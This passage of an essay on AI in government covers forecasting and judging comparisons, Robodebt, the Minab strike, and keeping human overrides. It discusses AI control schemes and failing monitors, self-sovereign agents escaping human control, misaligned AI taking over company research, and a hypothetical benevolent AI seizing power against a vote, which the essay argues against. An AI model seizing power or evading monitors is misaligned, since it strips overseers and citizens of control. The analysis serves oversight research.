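Competition is the best reason to expect instability. Mowshowitz quotes "roon", a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, as saying that organisations tend to succeed by giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals. A ministry that waits for human approval may lose to another country's ministry that doesn't. If that is true of armies and companies too, those that keep people in charge will fall behind those that don't.

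The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed a way to keep control without giving up on very capable AI. As Mowshowitz summarises it, people would use AI to monitor and restrain other AI, and would keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones so that the aligned systems could keep the others too weak to endanger the world. Barak does not think this will happen on the present path, where he expects people to lose control quickly. His proposal needs a cap on the rate of progress, and he knows of no good way to set or enforce one.

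Whether the lead is enough depends on defence. If misaligned systems are six months behind and the level of ability that endangers the world never changes, the lead delays the danger from them by only six months. The proposal can work for longer only if the aligned systems strengthen the world's defences at least as fast as the misaligned ones improve. That is plausible for software, where a flaw stays repaired, but less so for engineered diseases, since each new one may need a new vaccine. The defenders would also have to deal with what Ball calls "self-sovereign" agents, which Axios says could earn money and buy their own computing power beyond human control.

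Monitoring also has to work, and GPT-6 Astra's monitors mostly failed. Even if monitoring worked, a country under Barak's plan might do poorly on the reversal test. Its legislature could dismiss the aligned AI that was holding back the misaligned AI, but that would expose the country to attack. Having several independent suppliers of defensive AI would partly solve this problem, because the legislature could replace any one of them, though it would always need at least one.

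A halt avoids these problems while it lasts. But it is also unstable, and its collapse could start the kind of race that leaves nobody time to prevent handover. A tax office could also come to depend completely on the models it already has, even during a halt. Mowshowitz's claim is therefore too strong if it means that a halt is enough. If he means that nothing else could ever work, that remains unproven.

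Both positions need governments to agree on a limit to AI capability and check that nobody exceeds it, but they differ over whether the limit should allow superintelligence. Barak's higher limit would bring more of the benefits if monitoring works on systems more capable than the people and models monitoring them. Nobody has shown that monitoring does, so for now the lower limit is the better choice.

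### A wise ruler that most people reject

Suppose everyone competent to judge accepts a proof that an AI is benevolent, will remain so, and is wiser than any parliament. The AI offers to govern, and 70% of citizens vote no. Everyone also accepts that parliament's mistakes will kill 100,000 people a year whom the AI would have saved. May the AI take power anyway?

*Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) mentions a recent poll in which a large majority rejected a carefree life as well-kept pets, with AI doing nearly all the work and making nearly all the decisions. People who reject that life may be choosing badly by their own standards, but they understand what they are being offered.

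The best argument for the AI taking power is that the majority's choice also kills people who didn't make it. If the deaths were spread evenly, about 30,000 a year would be among the minority that wanted the AI, and children would die without having had a vote. Courts already overrule majorities to protect people from serious harm. But this majority has chosen a worse government over a better one, as voters have often done, and hasn't attacked anyone. Few people think a losing candidate may seize power because more people would have lived under their government. If wisdom alone gave the AI the right to take power, a capable general who could save a thousand lives would have that right too.

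The AI's benevolence also makes the seizure less likely. An AI that cared about these citizens would have to care that they wanted to govern themselves, and might decline to rule them for that reason. If it took power anyway, the proof would have shown only that the AI cared about their welfare as it understood it, and the 70% would have been right to be wary.

The AI could still do much good as an adviser. Before every important vote, it could publish a recommendation and an estimate of how many people would die if parliament ignored it. If parliament followed the advice in cases that accounted for nine-tenths of the avoidable deaths, the number of these deaths would fall from 100,000 a year to 10,000. Those 10,000 people would die because parliament kept the final say, and its members would have to defend that to the families. The AI would also have to give only reasons that people could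 check, because a sufficiently persuasive adviser could otherwise rule without holding office. After some years of good advice, the citizens might vote to let it run the health service, provided that a later vote could reverse the decision.

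## How well AI systems and governments decide

The wise ruler that citizens voted down was assumed to be better than any parliament. It takes evidence to establish whether real AI systems decide better than real officials, and the answer depends on the kind of decision.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison of AI systems and officials requires both to decide the same cases, because an AI that handles only routine claims will make fewer mistakes than officials who get the difficult ones. Each case must also have a right answer that neither side can influence. And someone has to weigh the harm each kind of error does, as well as count the errors. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 100 eligible people and wrongly pay 400 ineligible ones, while an AI handling the same claims wrongly refuses 300 and wrongly pays 100. The AI makes fewer mistakes (400 against 500), but if a wrongful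 refusal does five times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the AI does more harm overall (1,600 units against 900).

Forecasting contests meet these conditions. Everyone answers the same questions, the outcomes show who was right, and a scoring rule sets the penalty for each error in advance. Most policy choices don't meet them. If a city builds a tramline, nobody can observe how the same city would have fared with more buses instead, and residents may disagree about whether faster journeys were worth the higher taxes.

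### Forecasting

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question against the professionals, with zero meaning a tie.

| Contest | Bot team's score |
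|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point deficit is roughly equivalent to assigning the actual outcome a probability of 41% instead of 50%. A deficit of 0.26 points is equivalent to assigning it 49.9% instead of 50%. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer's about 94% of the time, so the result is a tie.

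Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Most bots did much worse than the best ones, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so a government buying forecasts would have to know which systems to trust.

Other contests give similar results. In August, de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second in September, the first win for any AI. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on the institute's own test.

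*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) objects that many of that test's questions come with a prediction market's current price, so a forecaster can do well by copying it. None of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the price they were given. The criticism applies to both human and AI forecasters, but not to the Metaculus results.

Governments often need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they adopt a policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the remaining challenges for AI. They are hard to score because governments try only one of the possible policies. AI's record therefore supports using it to predict next year's tax revenue or hospital admissions, but provides much less support for using it to decide which tax to raise.

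### AI and human judges

Legal cases are closer to government decisions, and researchers can invent cases in which the law seems to give one answer. Klerman and Spamann tested 61 American federal judges this way in an experiment published in 2024. Each judge had 50 minutes to decide which state's law should set the damages for a woman badly hurt in a car accident. Nebraska's law allowed her the full $750,000, while Kansas's capped the award at $250,000.

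Some judges imagined sitting in Wyoming, where courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others imagined sitting in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that favors the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took that to be the state where both parties lived. They also varied which party seemed more sympathetic.

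In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same documents to OpenAI's GPT-5 in 200 separate runs. The model chose the legally correct state every time, while the judges had chosen it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on the model or the judges. But in an earlier experiment, a simulated war crimes appeal, a sympathetic defendant influenced 31 federal judges but not the older GPT-4o (Posner and Saran, 2026, *Judge AI*).

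How far the judges fell short depends on what counts as a mistake. On average, they followed the law about 45% of the time in the versions of the case set in South Dakota, compared with about 77% under Wyoming's rule. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one answer, so a fairer comparison might be the AI's 100% against the judges' 77%, though the groups were small.

Many judges also seem to have avoided the cap because it left a badly injured woman without full compensation. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%. Kansas's supreme court struck down the cap in 2019, after the experiment. A judge who avoided it was therefore wrong by the test's standard but consistent with the direction the law was taking, whereas GPT-5 would have kept applying it indefinitely.

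The choice of model matters as much as the choice between human and machine. Google's Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, but GPT-4.1 got only 50% because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the rule was. It therefore got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, and a court system that relied on it would repeat that mistake in every courtroom.

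*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tests how far advocates can sway 20 AI models acting as judges. It predicts that users of legal decision tools will probably favour open-weight models, partly for security. Closed models usually perform better. The two open models that Posner and Saran tested, both from Meta, followed the law in 75% and 50% of cases.

Two hundred runs of GPT-5 are more like one judge answering 200 times than like 200 judges. The experiments are good evidence for using AI in decisions where the rule is clear and consistency matters most, such as routine benefit claims. They are weaker evidence for using it where a judge must decide whether a rule has become unjust.

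### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

The worst known failures of automated government involved much simpler software than GPT-5. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people on benefits who had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually covered a whole year. The scheme divided the yearly total evenly among the fortnights and treated any difference from what a person had reported as a likely debt.

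Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. Averaging her earnings over the year would give her an income of A$1,000 a fortnight. She would appear to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and she would have to find old payslips to prove that she had reported everything correctly.

The Australian government claimed about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from some 433,000 people. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two men who had killed themselves while facing such debts. In its 2023 report, the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

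The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose claims for officials to check, and lacking Dutch nationality raised a claimant's risk score. A high score only led to a check, but officials then demanded a whole year's benefit back over small errors, such as an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. These demands left families owing tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

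| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Did the sum as designed, but a yearly average can't show fortnightly income | Gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality |
| Officials | Went ahead despite legal advice in 2014 that averaging could not establish a debt | Treated small mistakes as fraud and ignored complaints |
| Law and courts | Tribunals rejected averaging in individual cases, but the government continued until a court case in 2019 | The highest administrative court upheld full repayment until 2019 |

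More accurate software would not have fixed either scheme. Error-free calculations would have produced the same false debts from the same yearly totals, and a Dutch model that ignored nationality would still have sent parents into a system that ruined people over small errors. Many of the Dutch victims came to officials' attention through investigations of whole childcare agencies, not through the model.

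Automation made Robodebt much larger. Staff previously checked about 20,000 cases a year, often by contacting employers. The new system could start that many in a week, and it removed from the process the people most likely to notice that the debts were wrong.

These scandals show how automated government can fail, but not how often it fails compared with officials working alone, because nobody ran the same claims through both. Officials' scattered mistakes rarely lead to a royal commission, so a list of scandals makes automation look worse by comparison.

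### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. Other counts of the dead range from about 150 to 175. US officials have confirmed to journalists that the United States was involved, but by July the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame, according to the Associated Press (2026).

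American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests and ranks targets, and helps match them with weapons. With its help, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. People still dispute whether AI caused the mistake in Minab, failed to prevent it, or had little to do with it.

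The best-documented fault dates back to 2019. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site that year. The analyst recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, and nobody corrected the database.

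Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blame the strike on those who compile target lists. They say a simple internet search or a closer comparison of satellite images could have prevented it. By their account, the military used AI too little where it would have helped.

A later account, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), gives AI a larger role. It summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The officials listed overreliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts, which doesn't support the newsletter's headline. The two explanations are compatible, because an old database could have supplied the error and a fast targeting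 system could have left people less time to catch it.

Accounts of Claude's part also conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* finds that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role in selecting targets, and Albergotti describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents.

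Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported. If a supplier can't find out how the military used its model, there is little reason to rely on its assurances about that use.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outsiders therefore don't know whether Maven recommended the school as a target, how long anyone spent reviewing it, or whether commanders ordered the optional check of the underlying intelligence.

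American forces also made deadly targeting mistakes before this war. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) recalls strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians in 2021. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early uses of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that they reduced civilian harm, which increased. But the wars and targets differed, so neither record shows what the same commanders would have done with and without AI.

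### When people accept a machine's advice

Automation bias means accepting advice from a machine when one should have questioned it. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 2023 by asking 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
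|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group missed more than half of the machine's errors. If a system made 50 errors, reviewers who performed like these would miss 27 to 40 of them. In a 2012 review of earlier studies, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found a smaller effect, with wrong advice from medical software raising the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

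People may defer to any confident adviser, not only to machines. In three Dutch experiments that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published in 2023, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert who gave the same advice. One experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, who took part soon after the childcare scandal and may have been unusually wary.

Machines can produce more advice than human experts can. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that the ability to cross-check was eroding. If checking each target took an hour, 1,000 a day would require 42 people on duty at all times, and 5,000 would require 208. If an army bought the faster system but kept the same number of reviewers, a human would still approve each strike, but would have about 12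 minutes to check it instead of an hour.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised that tenders would be free of corruption. Diella had begun that January as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people find services and get official documents.

Diella's new title gave it no independent power. The president's decree made Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, and Rama said that decisions on tenders would move to Diella step by step. The appointment was therefore a plan to delegate those decisions, and Rama could withdraw it.

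A corrupt official can still rig a tender judged by a machine that can't take bribes, either by writing the tender so that only one company could win or by changing the machine's instructions. In December 2025 a court put the head of the agency that developed Diella, Albania's AI system, under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged tender-rigging. Albania could test whether Diella chooses better than officials by having both rank the same bids independently, then comparing the price and quality of the finished work.

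### Whether people would trust AI to decide

Public support for AI in government depends heavily on what people are asked. In a 2019 survey by IE University in Spain, a quarter of Europeans favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. In 2021 the university asked about giving some parliamentary seats to an algorithm, and 51% of Europeans approved. Two-thirds of Spaniards supported the idea, while 69% of Britons opposed it. Opinions may have changed between the surveys, but the 2021 proposal also meant fewer politicians, which many people would welcome regardless of what they thought of AI.

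People seem readier to accept AI for finding facts than for choosing goals. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults in June 2025, 70% wanted AI to play at least a small part in looking for fraud in benefit claims, but 60% wanted it to play no part in deciding how to govern the country. However, both Robodebt and the Dutch scandal began with a search for fraud.

The procedure an AI follows can matter as much as the decision it reaches. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia described legal proceedings to about 6,000 people for *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). Participants generally thought human judges were fairer than AI ones. But they rated an AI judge that held a hearing and gave understandable reasons about as highly as a human judge who did neither. The Australians who received Robodebt letters got no hearing before the debt appeared and no clear explanation of how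 the government had calculated it.

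## Which decisions to reserve to humans, and how to keep them

A government can reduce the risk of another Robodebt by asking five questions before it automates a decision:

1. Can anyone measure whether the decisions are good?
2. Can the government undo a mistake?
3. Can the person affected contest the decision?
4. How fast must someone decide?
5. Does the decision choose a goal, or only the means to a goal that people have already chosen?

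Delegation is safest when officials can measure success and undo mistakes, people can appeal, and the goal is settled. Speed is often the best reason to let a machine decide, but it also leaves people less time to catch the machine's errors.

### Tax returns, interest rates and missile warnings

| | Flagging tax returns for audit | Setting an interest rate | Deciding whether to retaliate after a nuclear missile warning |
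|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable? | Yes, if the office also audits a random sample | Partly, because nobody sees what a different rate would have done | Hardly, because real attacks are too rare |
| Reversible? | Mostly | The rate is, but lost jobs may not come back | No |
| Contestable? | Yes, by appeal | Only through politics | No |
| Time available | Months | Weeks between meetings | Minutes |
| Goal or means? | Mostly means | Both | Goal |

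Using a model to flag tax returns for audit involves a choice of goals that is easy to overlook. The model can look for the returns most likely to contain an error or for those with the most unpaid tax. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers 2.9 to 4.7 times as often as others. They calculated that looking for the returns most likely to contain an error would have caused a higher audit rate for Black taxpayers, but looking for the most unpaid tax would not have. Legislators should choose the goal, and a model can then do the flagging.

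Interest rates mix goals and means more thoroughly. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for them:

rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) + ½ × output gap.

The output gap is the percentage by which an economy produces more or less than it can sustain. If inflation is 4% and output is 2% below the sustainable level, the formula gives an interest rate of 6%. If the weight on output is 1 instead of ½, it gives 5%. An AI might estimate inflation and output better than a committee of economists, but the choice of weight depends on how much unemployment people will accept to bring inflation down. Central banks usually have weeks between decisions, so they could get most of the benefit by taking an AI's advice, without delegating the decision to it.

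The answers conflict most for the missile warning, where speed favours a machine and everything else favours a person. Suppose that a real attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and that a warning system detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm once a decade. Only about 1% of its alarms would be real. A better system that gave one false alarm a century would raise that share to only about 9%. With either system, an automatic response would be much more likely to start a nuclear war than to respond to a real attack.

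Governments can also give themselves more time to decide. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can wait, because it could still retaliate after an attack. Governments can also separate the decision to shoot down an incoming missile from the decision to fire back. Interception may have to happen within seconds, and a mistake does limited damage, though it can still kill. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen.

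A government should reserve a decision for humans if the decision sets a goal or if a mistake would be catastrophic and irreversible. The need for speed justifies an exception only when waiting for a human would be as disastrous as a mistake and nobody can find a way to gain time.

### What law and diplomacy already reserve

| Rule | What it says | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation | People have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises |
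| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | People must be able to oversee, override and stop high-risk systems | A duty to make control possible, not to use it |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No definition or inspections |
| US account of the Trump–Xi talks, November 2026 | Humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI | No published text |

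If a company uses the contract or consent exception in Article 22 of the GDPR to refuse someone automatically, that person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's highest court limited this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

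Article 14 covers areas such as welfare benefits and hiring. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias. The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. But the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

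Neither article does much to reserve the three decisions compared above to humans. Setting an interest rate isn't a decision about an individual, and a tax flag usually has no legal effect until an official acts on it. Under the AI Act's preamble, systems for ordinary tax proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement tools. The Act excludes military systems altogether, so keeping the most dangerous of the three decisions with humans depends on diplomacy.

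In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It was not a treaty, and it left open how much AI may influence the warnings and advice that a president receives.

The 2026 understanding is broader but has even less backing. At the White House in September, Xi called for AI to stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue and incident channel among the results, but no rule on human control. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI (The News International's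 *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026)).

Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work. It is publicly unclear whether choosing targets counts as a military decision, or whether someone who approves a machine's list of targets is "involved". "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", so the strike on the school in Minab would have complied if a person approved it.

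Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. He based this position on human responsibility, and warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure it. He thinks many of the ethical principles are already known and that the world now needs institutions to apply them.

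This argument applies even if the machine decides better, because a family that has lost someone can demand an explanation from a minister or general and have them removed. A law could name a responsible official without requiring them to make every decision, as Albania's decree did for its AI minister. But it is unfair to hold someone responsible for a decision they had no real chance to change.

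### When a person can really say no

An effective override has four conditions:

- **Information:** the person can see evidence that doesn't come only from the system.
- **Time:** they can examine it before the decision takes effect.
- **Competence:** they know enough to recognise a mistake.
- **Authority:** they can refuse without being punished for it.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He knew the system was unreliable, he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, and ground radar showed nothing. He correctly reported a false alarm. His superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his log properly, which gave other officers little encouragement to do the same.

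A human signature can satisfy a rule without meeting these conditions. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors had the competence and authority to refuse to sign, but they had no time and did not open the patients' files. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine tests.

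Properly reviewing each case costs much more than signing it. An office that handles 100,000 cases a year would need about ten full-time reviewers to spend ten minutes on each. A government that won't pay for them should admit that it has delegated the decisions to AI, then spend the money it has on appeals and thorough checks of a random sample. This would protect people better than having an official sign every file, which makes the AI's decisions look like human ones.

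How often reviewers overrule a machine is a poor measure of whether they are paying attention. An official who accepts 99% of recommendations may be careless, or the machine may be right 99% of the time. Airports use a better test. They insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans and count how many the staff notice. A benefits office could plant 100 wrong recommendations among several thousand real ones, and correct any that got through before they affected anyone. If officials caught only 30, they would probably be missing most of the machine's real errors too.

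Reviewers can also lose their competence without anyone noticing. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that they can go on sounding competent long after they have lost the ability to do the work themselves, and that this is worse when the AI system works well, because no failure exposes the loss. A 2025 study of Polish doctors gives some support. After their clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. Officials could keep their skills by deciding a small random share of cases without AI, which would also show whether the AI still does better than they do.

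More human control isn't always safer, because an override is dangerous when the person with authority lacks information. In 2002, two aircraft were about to collide over Überlingen in Germany. One crew received an automatic instruction to climb, but an air traffic controller, who couldn't see that instruction, told them to descend. They obeyed him, while the other crew followed their own system's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided and 71 people died. Pilots now have to follow the automatic system even if a controller contradicts it.

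### Losing influence without a coup

Overrides protect people only while governments have reasons to keep them in place. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the state, the economy and culture even if AI never advances suddenly and no one deliberately seizes power.

They argue that people influence a state explicitly, by voting, and implicitly, because it needs their labour, taxes and service. Ball also stressed this dependence. The need for skilled workers and motivated armies encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. If AI meets these needs instead, a government loses practical reasons to listen to its citizens, even if elections continue.

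Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. Their points about welfare payments and lobbying combine into a feedback loop:

1. Companies replace workers with cheaper AI, so wages and the taxes on them fall.
2. The government taxes AI profits instead, and uses some of the money to support people without jobs.
3. Those people now depend on the government for their income, while the government depends on AI companies for its revenue.
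4. The companies use this influence to obtain looser rules on automation. A government that refuses may lose the industry to another country.
5. Looser rules let companies replace more workers, and the loop begins again.

Suppose taxes on workers provide 60% of a government's revenue. If a third of workers went on strike and stopped paying, the government would lose 20% of its revenue. If automation had cut the workers' share to 15%, the same strike would cost it only 5%. The welfare payments in the second step prevent poverty, but they also give the government power over their recipients.

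Pensioners are a counterexample. Most no longer work or serve in the army, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. Norway has also stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, though it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Research on other oil states is divided. Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil has helped dictators stay in power since about 1980, while Haber and Menaldo (2011) found no general tendency for natural resources to cause dictatorship. Elections can protect people whose work the state doesn't need, but pensioners have always lived in countries that needed other people's work.

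AI could also strengthen citizens' political influence. If everyone had a capable assistant that followed public affairs and argued for their interests, officials might find voters harder to ignore. Kulveit and colleagues include such "AI delegates" among their proposals. However, they argue that making each AI system obey its user isn't enough, because an AI that obeys a company will still help that company replace workers and lobby ministers.

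Another objection is that the paper assumes today's institutions serve people fairly well. Gilens and Page (2014) studied 1,779 policy questions in the United States and found that average citizens had little independent influence on the results. If they are right, people have less influence to lose. But the finding also suggests that votes alone are weak protection, which makes losing the other kinds of influence more worrying.

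The argument is still a forecast. Labour's share of the American economy has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, and the loop depends on it falling a long way. The authors propose tracking that share, along with AI's own share of output and its role in making laws. They expect rules that require human oversight to be mostly "stopgaps", because the more a rule costs, the more companies and countries will gain by evading it.

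A government should first reserve the decisions that let people take other decisions back, such as who may vote, who commands the army and police, and whether to renew or cancel a delegation. Requiring a person to approve every parking fine does nothing to keep citizens powerful. Officials might also use support payments to punish opponents, so these payments need protection, for example a legal right to the money that courts can enforce.

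### How much AI research companies have automated

AI companies could lose effective control of their own research before governments lose control of anything. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Apollo Research warns of a significant chance that a company will eventually and unknowingly let a misaligned AI control its research and development. Apollo uses "handoff" for the growing transfer of work, review and decisions to AI agents, and reports that the companies expect to complete it in 2027 or 2028. Whoever controls the research shapes the systems that governments will later use, even though the handoff itself transfers no public authority.

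Companies now choose what to disclose, when, and by what measure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that information about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases, and that recent transparency laws don't focus on it. Apollo wants a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set up a task force that would quickly write a common reporting standard. Companies would report directly to the government, or through the safety reports that laws already require, or both. The standard's first version would focus on how far AI has taken over review and decision-making.

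Anthropic has shown what such a report might contain. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Research and development work that Claude led, August 2026 | About 26%, up from under 1% in February |
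| Work that AI did fully autonomously | None of the work measured |
| Agent actions that live monitoring blocked | About 1 in 47,000, from over a billion decisions in August |
| Conversations flagged for further checks after the fact | About 100,000 a week |
| Flagged conversations passed to human reviewers | About 50 a week |

A government planning a slowdown would need to know about the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. The monitoring figures are harder to judge. People see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged conversations, so oversight depends mostly on automated systems. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Planting violations would help to show which is true, as it would in a benefits office.

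The 26% figure also comes largely from Claude. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude studied how staff and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. The figure may be accurate, but a government worried about misaligned AI shouldn't rely on the AI's account of its own role. Outside auditors could rate 1,500 of the tasks themselves, enough to estimate a share of 26% to within about two percentage points.

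The average share of work that AI leads can hide who makes the most important decisions. AI might lead 90% of routine experiments while people decide what to train and when a model is safe to use, or it might lead only a quarter of the work, including the safety tests. A useful report would therefore list the most important decisions separately. It would also say whether the people approving them had the information, time, competence and authority to refuse, since a company could otherwise count a decision as human because an employee clicked "approve".

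Even a detailed list of decisions would miss some dangers. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes AI systems that in practice make society's most important decisions from systems with enough ability and power to take over if they tried. A company could let humans make every major decision and still give its agents enough access to take control of its computers, so reports should cover access and permissions too. They should also include measurements of results. Hobbhahn (2026) notes in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that Claude made the training code for a small model run 52 times faster in April 2026, up from three times faster in May 2025. That kind of progress could change the pace of research even if AI's share of the work stayed the same.

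Reports on automation can show a government how much depends on whether the AI is aligned and how much time people have left to find out, though they can't establish whether it is. Reporting is also far cheaper than a halt and needs no agreement with China. But it will change little unless the law sets in advance what must happen at a given level of automation, such as admitting inspectors before AI takes over the review of safety tests. If officials wait until a company reports that AI is doing the research without people, those who could have checked it may already have moved to other work.
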